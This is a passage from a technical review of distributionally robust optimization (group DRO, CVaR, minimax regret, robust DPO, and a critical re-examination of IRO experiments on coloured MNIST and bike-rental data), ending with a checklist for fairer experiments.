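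Finding $q^*$ requires the loss on every training example, which is too slow for large datasets. Levy and colleagues compute it within each minibatch instead, which underestimates the worst case on average. If half of all examples have loss 0 and half have loss 1, CVaR at level 0.5 is 1. In a random minibatch of two, CVaR is the larger of the two losses, which averages 0.75. This bias falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the minibatch size for CVaR, and in inverse proportion to the minibatch size for the chi-square penalty.

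With convex losses, the number of gradients needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum then doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For CVaR it grows as $1/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon^2)$, so protecting the worst 1% takes about ten times as many gradients as protecting the worst 10%. In experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet, the sampled methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradients than methods that use the whole dataset at each step. Their bias was negligible even with minibatches of ten.

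### How the step differs from MGDA's

Both group DRO and MGDA step against a weighted average of the domains' gradients. Group DRO computes the weights from the sizes of the risks, regardless of the gradients' directions, while MGDA computes them from the gradients alone.

With the earlier gradients $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$ and risks $R_1=1$ and $R_2=10$, an MGDA step of size $\gamma$ lowers both risks by $0.4\gamma$. Group DRO soon moves nearly all the weight to the second domain, and a step then lowers $R_2$ by about $2\gamma$ and raises $R_1$ by about $2\gamma$. If the risks were swapped, MGDA's step would be the same, but group DRO would move nearly all the weight to the first domain.

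Adding a constant to one domain's risk does not affect MGDA, because the gradient stays the same, but it can make group DRO put all its weight on that domain. Measuring one domain's risk in smaller units lowers that domain's weight under MGDA, as shown earlier, but raises it under group DRO, because the risk becomes a larger number.

The methods also stop at different places. MGDA would leave the deployed model from the earlier example at $\theta=0.5$, with a second risk of 10.25. Group DRO would move it to $\theta=1.5$, which cuts the second risk to 2.25 but raises the first from 0.25 to the same level. Both risks would then be below 3, which MGDA cannot guarantee, but using group DRO would break a promise that no hospital will end up worse off.

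### When the minimax model is Pareto optimal

A minimax model is weakly Pareto optimal, because a model with lower risk on every domain would also have a lower maximum risk, which is impossible. But another model can still dominate it. Suppose a model's risks at two hospitals are $1+\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_2^2$. Every model with $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2$ between $-1$ and 1 has a maximum risk of 1, so all of them are minimax models, but $(0,0)$ dominates the rest.

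Group DRO does not find $(0,0)$. The second hospital's weight shrinks exponentially because its risk is always lower than the first's, so the updates to $\theta_2$ shrink too quickly to bring it to 0. Starting from $\theta_2=0.5$ and equal weights, with $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, $\theta_2$ never falls below 0.41. The second hospital keeps a risk of at least 0.17 that the learner could have removed without raising the first hospital's risk.

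Either of two conditions ensures that no other model dominates the minimax model. The first is that the minimax model is unique, because a model that dominated it would have a highest risk no greater than its own and would therefore also be minimax. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* that a strictly convex loss guarantees uniqueness, because it makes the worst-case risk strictly convex. The second condition is a saddle point at which every domain has positive weight. The model at that point minimises the weighted sum of the risks, and a model that dominated it would have a lower sum. Neural networks don't automatically satisfy either condition, but a learner can instead add a second stage that minimises the average risk while holding the highest risk at its minimum.

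### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. Its average and worst-case training risks are then both near their minimum, so DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

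The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test data. The first two columns show networks trained to convergence with standard settings, and the third shows group DRO with early stopping. For the last three columns, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation and training time of each method separately. The upweighting method samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | ERM, standard | DRO, standard | DRO, early stopping | ERM, tuned | Upweighting, tuned | DRO, tuned |
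|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, every network fit at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group. On new data, DRO scored about the same as ERM on two of the three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods scored about the same on all three, but DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. A much stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well as early stopping on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

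Regularisation alone is not enough. Under the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on the rare group first. DRO reached 84.6% with the same penalty. But these settings hurt ERM and so exaggerate DRO's advantage, which makes the tuned columns a fairer comparison. In those columns, sampling the groups equally accounts for most of the gain on images: 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Adapting the weights during training made a large difference, 13 points, only on MultiNLI, where equal sampling overemphasised the rare group. Improving worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

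Models also overfit small groups more than large ones. Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_i}$ to the training risk of a group with $n_i$ examples before identifying the worst group. With $C=2$, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

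All of these results require a group label for every training example. The tuned ones also require validation data with enough examples of the rare groups to tell when to stop training.

### Noisy domains and training on regret

Group DRO keeps raising the weight of a hospital with noisy labels because every model has high risk there, so the other hospitals' data count for less and less. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows the effect with two distributions over a single number. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

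| Prediction | Risk, first | Risk, second | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives 0.6. This lowers the risk by 0.03 on the second distribution, where 0.25 of the risk is unavoidable noise, but raises it by 0.21 on the first. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

To train on regret, Agarwal and Zhang first fit a separate model to each distribution and record its risk, $\hat R_i^{\min}$. They then alternate between fitting a model to the current mixture and updating the weights by

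$$q_i\leftarrow q_i\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,(\hat R_i(\theta)-\hat R_i^{\min})\bigr),$$

followed by rescaling. Apart from the subtraction, this is the weight update of group DRO. A noisy hospital gains weight only to the extent that a better model for it exists.

Suppose no distribution in the set makes any example more than $B$ times as likely as the training distribution does. The trained model's largest regret then exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order $B/\sqrt n$. The excess falls as $B/n$ if the loss is squared, the class of models is convex, and some model has nearly zero regret on every distribution in the set. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO's worst-case risk cannot in general approach its optimum that fast, because risk includes noise that regret subtracts, and this noise makes risk harder to estimate.

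The algorithm returns a list of models, and the user draws one at random. Agarwal and Zhang claim that the best random choice has the same largest regret as the best single model, but this is false without convexity. In the earlier example with risk profiles (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), the best single model has a largest regret of 0.6. Choosing between the first two by a coin toss gives an expected regret of 0.5 on each domain.

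Large networks cause a second difficulty because they can reach zero training loss, even on mislabelled examples. $\hat R_i^{\min}$ is then zero for every hospital, so regret equals risk and training on regret is the same as group DRO. To avoid this, the learner would have to estimate the lowest achievable risk on held-out data, or regularise the separate models as carefully as the shared one.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where DRO chooses better. Suppose three models have risks (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two distributions. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the second model, even though the third model's risk is only 0.01 higher on the first distribution and is 0.5 lower on the second. DRO picks the third. Without the first model, minimax regret would also pick the third.

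### How much data several distributions require

The goal of multi-distribution learning is to bring a model's highest risk over $d$ distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. The total number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension $V$ of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Learning one distribution takes about $V/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so drawing that many from each takes about $Vd/\varepsilon^2$.

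Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reduce this to

$$\frac{V+d}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches nearly the same bound independently. With $V=1{,}000$, ten hospitals and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total falls from 4 million examples to about 404,000. The algorithm plays the same game as group DRO, but the weights also decide where the next examples come from. It needs the freedom to order more slides from whichever hospital is going badly. A company with a fixed dataset from each hospital does not have that freedom.

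The output is again a random choice among models. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any method that must output a single fixed model from the class needs about $Vd/\varepsilon^2$ examples on some problems, which removes the saving. The randomness is a serious drawback for medical software, because two identical slides could receive different diagnoses.

Easier problems do not always bring larger savings. Suppose one model in the class is the best possible classifier at every hospital, and the only errors come from labels that are wrong with a probability safely below one half. For a single hospital, $V/\varepsilon$ examples are then enough. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that with a quarter of the labels wrong, $d$ hospitals together need at least on the order of

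$$\frac V\varepsilon+d\,\min\Bigl\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac V\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

The second term comes from having to check which hospitals a shared model works for, since telling an error rate of 0.25 from one of $0.25+\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels at each hospital. With $V=1{,}000$, ten hospitals and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 200,000 examples, compared with a million for learning from each hospital's data separately. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is about 11 million and separate learning takes 10 million, so sharing data saves nothing. The bound holds even if the learner may give each hospital its own model.

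Aiming for low regret is harder still. If the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of each hospital's own lowest error rate without knowing that rate, Hanashiro and colleagues add a term of order $d\sqrt V/\varepsilon$ to the number of examples needed, or about 32,000 more in the first case.

### Using unlabelled data from the place of use

Group DRO mixes whole domains, images and labels together. A company that already has unlabelled slides from the new hospital knows more than that, because it can see which images occur there. Guo and colleagues hold those images fixed and let only the labels vary. Their method, conditional group DRO, solves

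$$\min_\theta\max_q\ \sum_iq_i\ \mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim P_i(\cdot|X)}\,[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)],$$

where $Q_X$ is the new hospital's distribution of images and $P_i(\cdot|X)$ is the distribution of labels that hospital $i$ would give an image. A hospital whose images are hard but rare at the new site can no longer dominate training. When all the hospitals have the same distribution of images, the method reduces to group DRO.

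The training hospitals labeled only their own images, so the learner has to estimate how each hospital would have labeled the new ones. Guo and colleagues combine two estimates, one of the label probabilities and one of how much more common each kind of image is at the new site, so that the resulting error depends on the product of the two estimates' errors. If each estimate is off by 10%, the combined effect is on the order of 1%. To solve the minimax problem, they use Mirror Prox, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original point. This damps the circling described above.

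In a simulation with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than both group DRO and ERM. Of the three, only conditional group DRO minimises that risk, so the result mainly shows that the estimation works. The guarantee also assumes that the new hospital labels images as some fixed mixture of the old hospitals would. It fails if the new hospital labels one kind of tissue as one old hospital would and another kind as a different old hospital would.

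Guo and colleagues also find that the usual confidence intervals for the fitted coefficients can be wrong, because the estimate may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. This can happen when two hospitals label images almost identically, so that small changes in the data shift weight freely between them, or when one hospital is far worse than the rest, so that its weight reaches its maximum of 1. They instead construct intervals by solving the problem many times with small random changes to its estimated inputs.

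### A worst case for each objective

Taking a single maximum over hospitals decides how to trade them off. Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *From Dual Tracking to Clipping*, keep the trade-off open and apply DRO inside each objective. Hospital $i$'s objective becomes

$$\phi_i(\theta)=\sup_Q\bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-c\,D_f(Q\,\|\,P_i)\bigr\},$$

the highest risk over distributions near that hospital's data, with a penalty for distance. Dominance then compares the $\phi_i$ instead of the ordinary risks.

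This can distinguish models with the same ordinary risks. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on every slide from a hospital, while model B has a loss of 0.1 on nine slides out of ten and 1.1 on the tenth. Both average 0.2. With the chi-square penalty and $c=1$, $\phi$ is 0.2 for A and 0.245 for B, because B's losses have a variance of 0.09. A hospital that might soon receive more of the hard slides has reason to prefer A.

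Yang and colleagues train with MGDA on $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$. Like CVaR, each $\phi_i$ can be written as a minimisation over one number instead of a search over distributions. Their first algorithm estimates that number for each hospital in an inner loop before every step. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ examples to find a point where some weighted average of the gradients has length at most $\varepsilon$. Their second algorithm updates the numbers along with the model and caps the length of the gradients, which can otherwise grow without limit as the loss grows. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ examples, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of examples by 16, compared with 256 for the first algorithm. The bound for the momentum method MoCo on ordinary risks is also of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so the added robustness does not worsen the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

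As with ordinary MGDA, training can still stop at a model whose worst case is very poor for one hospital.

### Language models

Developers often tune language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. For a prompt with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=\beta\Bigl[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Bigr],$$

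where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The people who use the model later may prefer different answers from the people who marked the pairs.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the average of this loss with its worst case over a KL or Wasserstein ball around the preference data. In its experiments, DPO did worse when test preferences differed from training preferences, and both robust versions did better. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar extension of REBEL, another preference-tuning method.

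Mislabelled pairs cause the same trouble as a noisy hospital. Suppose the model favours the better answer with $m=2$ in each of two pairs, and an annotator has labelled one pair correctly and the other the wrong way round. The correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.13, and the mislabelled pair has a loss of 2.13. With a KL penalty of $c=1$, the mislabelled pair gets 7.4 times the weight of the correct one, and with $c=0.5$ it gets 55 times the weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the method's limits, and adds that the distance in a Wasserstein ball may not match what people regard as similar. Subtracting a baseline for each group of annotators, as regret training does, would help only if the errors were concentrated in some groups.

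Researchers have also applied group DRO to reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above that problem's average more likely. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them and treat the bins as groups. One of their methods, Prompt-GDRO, raises the weight of bins with a high average loss. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, measuring how often at least one of eight answers was correct. It improved on GRPO by a relative 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%, respectively.

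These gains are weaker evidence for worst-case training than they look. The bins change as the model learns, so training isn't lowering the highest risk over a fixed set of distributions. The loss that sets the weights is also a poor measure of failure. GRPO subtracts a problem's average score from the score of each answer, so the adjusted scores add up to zero. At the first update on a batch, the loss in the published formula therefore reduces to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The losses for a problem the model never solves and one it solves half the time then differ only in that penalty.

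Their other method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes for each problem while keeping the average at four. According to the analysis behind it, the number of answers should be proportional to the standard deviation of the problem's score. If half the problems have a 50% success rate and half have a 2% rate, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the first half should get about 6.2 answers each and the second about 1.8. This rule reduces noise in the gradient and gives the hardest problems fewer attempts, yet the relative gains were about the same as for Prompt-GDRO, at 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%.

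## Measuring and comparing the trained models

Group DRO produces one model, while IRO produces a model for every level of caution $\lambda$. Any comparison between them depends on who sets $\lambda$, what that person knows about the test domain, and how much computation each method may use.

### What to measure

The results of an augmented model $h(x,\lambda)$ form a table of risks, with a row for each $\lambda$ and a column for each test domain. Suppose the risks on two domains are (0.1, 0.4) at $\lambda=0$ and (0.3, 0.3) at $\lambda=1$. Operators who pick the better $\lambda$ for their domain get (0.1, 0.3), those who pick the worse one get (0.3, 0.4), and those who stay at $\lambda=1$ get (0.3, 0.3). Reporting only (0.1, 0.3) assumes that operators know which domain they are in.

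For their simulated and bike-rental data, Singh and colleagues reduce the table to one number, the maximum regret over levels:

$$\max_\lambda\Bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda\bigl(h(\cdot,\lambda)\bigr)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(h_\lambda)\Bigr],$$

where $h_\lambda$ is a separate model trained for that level alone. The measure is only as good as these reference models. On the bike data, IRO had lower risk than the reference at high $\lambda$, so its regret there was negative. The lowest risk that any method in the comparison reached at each level would be a better reference.

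Maximum regret also depends on a single level or domain, so a method can improve everywhere else without lowering it. A full report would also give the risk at each $\lambda$ and in each domain. It would measure computation in gradient evaluations or hours rather than steps, because one IRO step can require hundreds of risk estimates. Singh and colleagues give no running times.

### Simulated data and bike rentals

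In the simulation, each domain follows $Y=\theta_dX+\varepsilon$, where $X$ has mean 1. The slope $\theta_d$ is equally likely to lie between 1 and 1.1 or between $-1.1$ and $-1$. Singh and colleagues used 250 training domains and 250 test domains, each with 100 examples, and repeated the experiment five times.

The bike data contain 17,379 hourly records, and the task is to predict the number of rentals from the weather. Each season of each year is a domain. The models were trained on the first year's four seasons and tested on the second year's.

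The table shows the maximum regret, with standard errors. The first three methods train an ordinary model that does not take $\lambda$ as an input, and the others train augmented models.

| Training | Simulated, first comparison | Simulated, second comparison | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case ($\lambda=0$) | 6.177 ± 0.062 | | 4.81 ± 0.27 |
| Worst case ($\lambda=1$) | 2.010 ± 0.056 | | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
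| Uniform $\lambda$, ordinary model | 1.971 ± 0.010 | | |
| Beta(5, 5) prior | | 1.79 ± 0.12 | |
| Beta(5, 1) prior | | 1.57 ± 0.03 | |
| Uniform prior | | 0.935 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.13 |
| IRO | 0.867 ± 0.006 | 0.56 ± 0.00 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |

An ordinary model cannot respond to the operator's setting, so the large gaps between IRO and the first three methods mostly reflect the value of that ability. The augmented model with a uniform prior is a fair comparison because it also responds to the setting and differs from IRO only in how training picks $\lambda$.

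On the bike data, IRO's regret is 0.30 lower than the uniform prior's. Assuming the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, so five repetitions give only moderate evidence. In the second simulated comparison, the gap is 0.375, or about nine standard errors.

IRO has two different scores on the simulated data, 0.867 and 0.56. The standard errors are far too small for chance to explain the difference, and Singh and colleagues do not explain it. The two comparisons may have used different simulated domains or different networks, so only scores within a column are comparable. If 0.867 were correct for both comparisons, IRO's lead over the uniform prior would shrink from 0.375 to 0.07.

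A more basic problem is that the published design should make $\lambda$ irrelevant. Flipping the sign of every prediction swaps the two groups of domains, so a model and its sign-flipped version have the same CVaR at every level. Averaging the two gives a model that always predicts zero. If the loss is convex and penalizes errors in both directions equally, as squared error does, this model's CVaR is no higher than theirs, so always predicting zero is optimal at every $\lambda$.

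With 250 random domains, the two groups would differ slightly in size. Average-case training would then typically give a slope about 0.07 away from zero and, under squared error, a maximum regret of about 0.2, but the published figure is 6.177. The program may have used a different scale or an uneven mix of slopes. Singh and colleagues have released the code, which could explain the discrepancy. Until someone checks it, the simulated results are weak evidence for any of the methods.

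A second simulation, in the paper's appendix, would be a better test because the best slope depends on $\lambda$. It draws the slopes from a Beta(0.1, 0.2) distribution, which has a mean of 1/3 and puts much of its weight near 0 and 1. Under squared error, the best slope is about 1/3 for the average case and about 1/2 for the worst case. Singh and colleagues present these results only as plots, in which the risks change more smoothly with $\lambda$ under IRO than for separately trained models.

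None of these experiments tests the reason for choosing $Q$ again at every step. Singh illustrates that reason in *Imprecise Learning* with a uniform $Q$ that lowers two objectives for three steps and then lowers one by raising the other. IRO should avoid such steps. But the published results cover only the finished models, so it is unclear how often the uniform prior took such steps, whether IRO avoided them, or whether avoiding them lowered the final regret.

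### Coloured MNIST with ten environments

The main coloured MNIST experiment trains on a wider set of environments than the set on which every level of caution failed. As before, $e$ is the probability that a red digit has a positive label, and the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Seven of the ten training environments have $e$ between 0.01 and 0.14, so red digits in them nearly always have negative labels. The other three have $e$ equal to 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99. The test covers eleven environments, from $e=0$ to $e=1$ in steps of 0.1.

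Singh and colleagues say they drew the ten values from a Beta(0.9, 1) distribution, which they call long-tailed but which is nearly uniform. Ten draws from it would include seven or more values of at most 0.14, as theirs do, only about once in 3,000 tries. The ten values are still a reasonable test of uneven training data, but anyone repeating the experiment should copy them from the paper's appendix rather than draw new ones from the stated distribution.

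Regret here is the largest gap in accuracy, not in CVaR, between a model and the best classifier for each environment. That classifier uses whichever feature is more reliable, so its accuracy is the largest of 75%, $e$ and $1-e$. The table includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. The last column gives regret recalculated from the published accuracies.

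| Method | $e=0$ | $e=0.5$ | $e=1$ | Published regret | Recalculated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Uniform prior | 96.0 | 63.1 or 61.3 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| IRO | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Trained on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |

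The published regrets are one point too high for both ERM and group DRO, and 1.4 points too high for the model trained on grey digits. The uniform prior's accuracy at $e=0.5$ is 63.1% in the paper's main table and 61.3% in the appendix, probably because someone swapped two digits. None of these errors changes the ranking.

Some other rows are harder to explain because their accuracies don't follow a straight line in $e$. A fixed model's accuracy should do so, apart from sampling noise, because risk is linear in the distribution. Interpolating between ERM's accuracies at the two ends gives 82.5% at $e=0.2$, but the table has 78.0%. For IGA, a method that aligns gradients between environments, interpolation gives about 65% at $e=0.3$, but the table has 72.1%. Such gaps could come from very small test sets or from rows that combine different runs.

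Singh and colleagues report the better of two initialisations for each method, either random weights or a model already trained with ERM. If they chose between the two using the test environments, every row somewhat overstates the method's performance. The results have no error bars.

IRO's advantage over the uniform prior is larger in the full results than its 2-point advantage in regret suggests. IRO is more accurate in ten of the eleven environments, by 5 to 8 points between $e=0.4$ and $e=0.7$, and its average accuracy is about 3 points higher. It also beat the uniform prior in the narrow-set experiment with the variance penalty added, by 3 points when training started from random weights but by only 0.8 points when it started from ERM's weights.

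### How much the choice of $\lambda$ contributes

IRO's row combines results from several values of $\lambda$. Singh and colleagues use $\lambda=0$ for environments that resemble most of the training data and a value near 1 for the others. IRO's accuracy falls steadily from 95.8% at $e=0$ to 68.9% at $e=0.3$, then stays between 69.4% and 70.8%.

The appendix counts $e=0.4$ among the environments that suit $\lambda=0$. But if the first four accuracies came from the $\lambda=0$ model, that model should score only about 60% at $e=0.4$. The table has 69.4%, so that entry probably came from a more cautious $\lambda$. If Singh and colleagues chose this $\lambda$ after seeing the test accuracy, IRO's row shows the best accuracy an operator could get rather than the accuracy to expect.

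Straight lines through the published accuracies also give rough estimates for the other cases. An operator who always used the cautious level would score about 69% at $e=0$, a regret of about 31 points, which is close to V-REx and IRM. Being able to choose $\lambda$ therefore lowers regret by only about one point, although it raises accuracy at $e=0$ by about 27 points.

Choosing the wrong level could greatly reduce accuracy. If the $\lambda=0$ model's accuracy fell in a straight line, it would be about 7% at $e=1$. ERM's accuracy starts to fall at a similar rate, and ERM scored 28.3% at $e=1$. With either figure, an operator who wrongly expected typical data would lose more than 40 points compared with the cautious level.

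Linearity also implies that a single fixed model has a regret of at least 25 points. Its accuracies at $e=0$ and $e=1$ average to its accuracy at $e=0.5$, which cannot exceed 75%. It therefore scores at most 75% at one of the two ends, where the best classifier scores 100%. Switching between models could in principle reduce regret far below 25 points, but IRO, which does switch, has a regret of 29.7 points.

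A classifier that used only shape would be close to the limit and would have the best possible worst-case accuracy over these environments, so Group DRO should have produced a similar classifier. Instead, it scored 54.1% at $e=0$, even though seven of its training environments were close to $e=0$. Group DRO evidently did not come near the worst-case optimum in this experiment, so IRO's 16-point advantage over it is poor evidence against worst-case training in general.

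The comparison lacks a baseline in which the operator chooses from a small set of ordinary models. For example, the operator could use the ERM model up to $e=0.4$ and the group DRO model from $e=0.5$. Based on the published accuracies, this pair has a regret of 24.5 points, which is lower than IRO's, and an average accuracy of 74.4%, against 74.7% for IRO. The two models are trained for opposite ends of the CVaR range, so they are a natural pair rather than one picked to fit the results. Training them takes two ordinary runs and no search for $Q$.

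This calculation favours the menu in the same way that IRO is favoured, by assuming that the operator knows when to switch. IRO is also clearly better in the middle of the range, with 69.5% at $e=0.5$ against 64.5% for group DRO. With many domains and a gradual trade-off between them, a continuously adjustable model might be more useful than two separate models. But Coloured MNIST has only one misleading feature, so two models already cover most of what an operator could want.

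### Replications and larger tests

No other group appears to have published a replication of IRO's experiments, and no one appears to have published a test of IRO on a large collection of photographs or medical images. Larger tests of rival methods suggest caution about results from coloured MNIST. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) compares methods on four image domains whose initials match those of the four styles in Office-Home. Each column gives the accuracy on one domain that the models did not train on.

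| Method | A | C | P | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 51.9 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 67.6 |
| Group DRO | 60.4 | 52.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| V-REx | 60.7 | 53.0 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| IRM | 58.9 | 52.2 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

On coloured MNIST at $e=1$, the three specialised methods were 39 to 47 points more accurate than ERM. Here all three average lower than ERM. They are ahead on C, the hardest domain, by at most 1.1 points, and the uncertainties on those figures run from 0.4 to 1.6. The paper's new method averages 68.5%, less than a point above ERM.

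Coloured MNIST contains a shortcut so strong that a method's result depends on whether it avoids it. Photographs in different styles may contain no single shortcut like this, in which case a method that gives up useful features for stability loses accuracy. A good test of IRO on such data would be whether its $\lambda=0$ setting matches ERM on average and whether its cautious settings improve performance on the hardest domain. If the cautious settings did not help there, adjusting $\lambda$ would have little practical use.

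### Asking operators for a level of caution

All the IRO results assume that the operator can name a suitable $\lambda$. Singh and colleagues note that asking operators about their preferences may produce a probability distribution over $\lambda$ instead of one value. The model then cannot always match the operator's preferences. Suppose there are three domains and an operator's preference is split equally between the average and the worst case. Averaging the two objectives puts weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 on the risks, from highest to lowest. No single level of CVaR gives these weights, because the level that puts 2/3 on the highest risk puts 1/3 on the second and nothing on the third.

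*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), a later paper by three of IRO's four authors, studies the related problem of how to reward a forecaster for honestly reporting a set of probabilities, such as a 50–70% chance of rain. Ordinary scoring rules reward honest reports of a single probability, but earlier impossibility results show that these rules do not extend to sets when the forecaster has no information about how the decision-maker will use the report.

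In the proposed solution, the decision-maker reveals only a probability distribution over the rules that might turn the reported set into a decision, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case. This makes an honest report of the whole set the forecaster's best strategy. Revealing the exact rule would invite manipulation. For instance, 50–70% and 40–80% have the same midpoint, so a forecaster who knew that only the midpoint counted could report either.

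This does not solve IRO's problem, because the scheme elicits the forecaster's beliefs and assumes the decision-maker's attitude to risk is already known. It also requires the two to communicate, whereas IRO is meant for cases where the engineer cannot consult the doctor.

A simpler aid would show operators the risk in several familiar domains at a few values of $\lambda$ and let them choose one. On coloured MNIST, an operator would see that $\lambda=0$ gives 96% accuracy where colour has its usual meaning and very poor accuracy where that meaning is reversed, while a high $\lambda$ gives about 70% in both.

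Unlabelled data could also help. About 75% of red digits are below five at $e=0$, but only about 25% are at $e=1$, so the operator could estimate $e$ without labels. The company could also use that information to adapt the model directly, and a proper comparison would include a method that does so.

### A checklist for new experiments

- Compare IRO with an augmented model that has the same architecture and a uniform prior, and with a small menu of separately trained models. ERM, group DRO and V-REx also belong in the comparison, each with its own tuning. Let the operator choose by the same rule wherever there is a choice.

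- Tune every method without the test domains. One way is to hold out each training domain in turn, train on the rest and choose the settings that do best on the held-out domains. The rule for setting $\lambda$ needs the same treatment. For the bike data, that means fixing it before looking at the second year.

- Repeat each experiment with new starting weights and, in simulations, new domains. Run all the methods on the same draws and report the standard error of the difference between them. Twenty repetitions on the bike data instead of five would cut that error from about 0.15 to about 0.08.

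- Give every method the same amount of computation, including the search for good settings. If IRO takes as long as ten ordinary runs, its rival can be a menu of ten models or one larger model.

- Record the parameters of $Q$ during training. A Beta(1, 99) distribution, for example, has a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.01, so training would be following the average case almost exclusively. A narrow $Q$ is not always a fault, because the shortest average gradient may really lie at one level. It is a warning sign if the objectives at other levels stop falling or start to rise.

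- Check that the model uses $\lambda$. Run it on the same inputs at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ and count how many predictions change. Then compute the CVaR at each level for the model at every setting, including the mismatched ones. If all the settings give the same values, the model ignores $\lambda$. If the model set to 0.2 has a lower CVaR at level 0.8 than the model set to 0.8, the dial does not do what its label promises.
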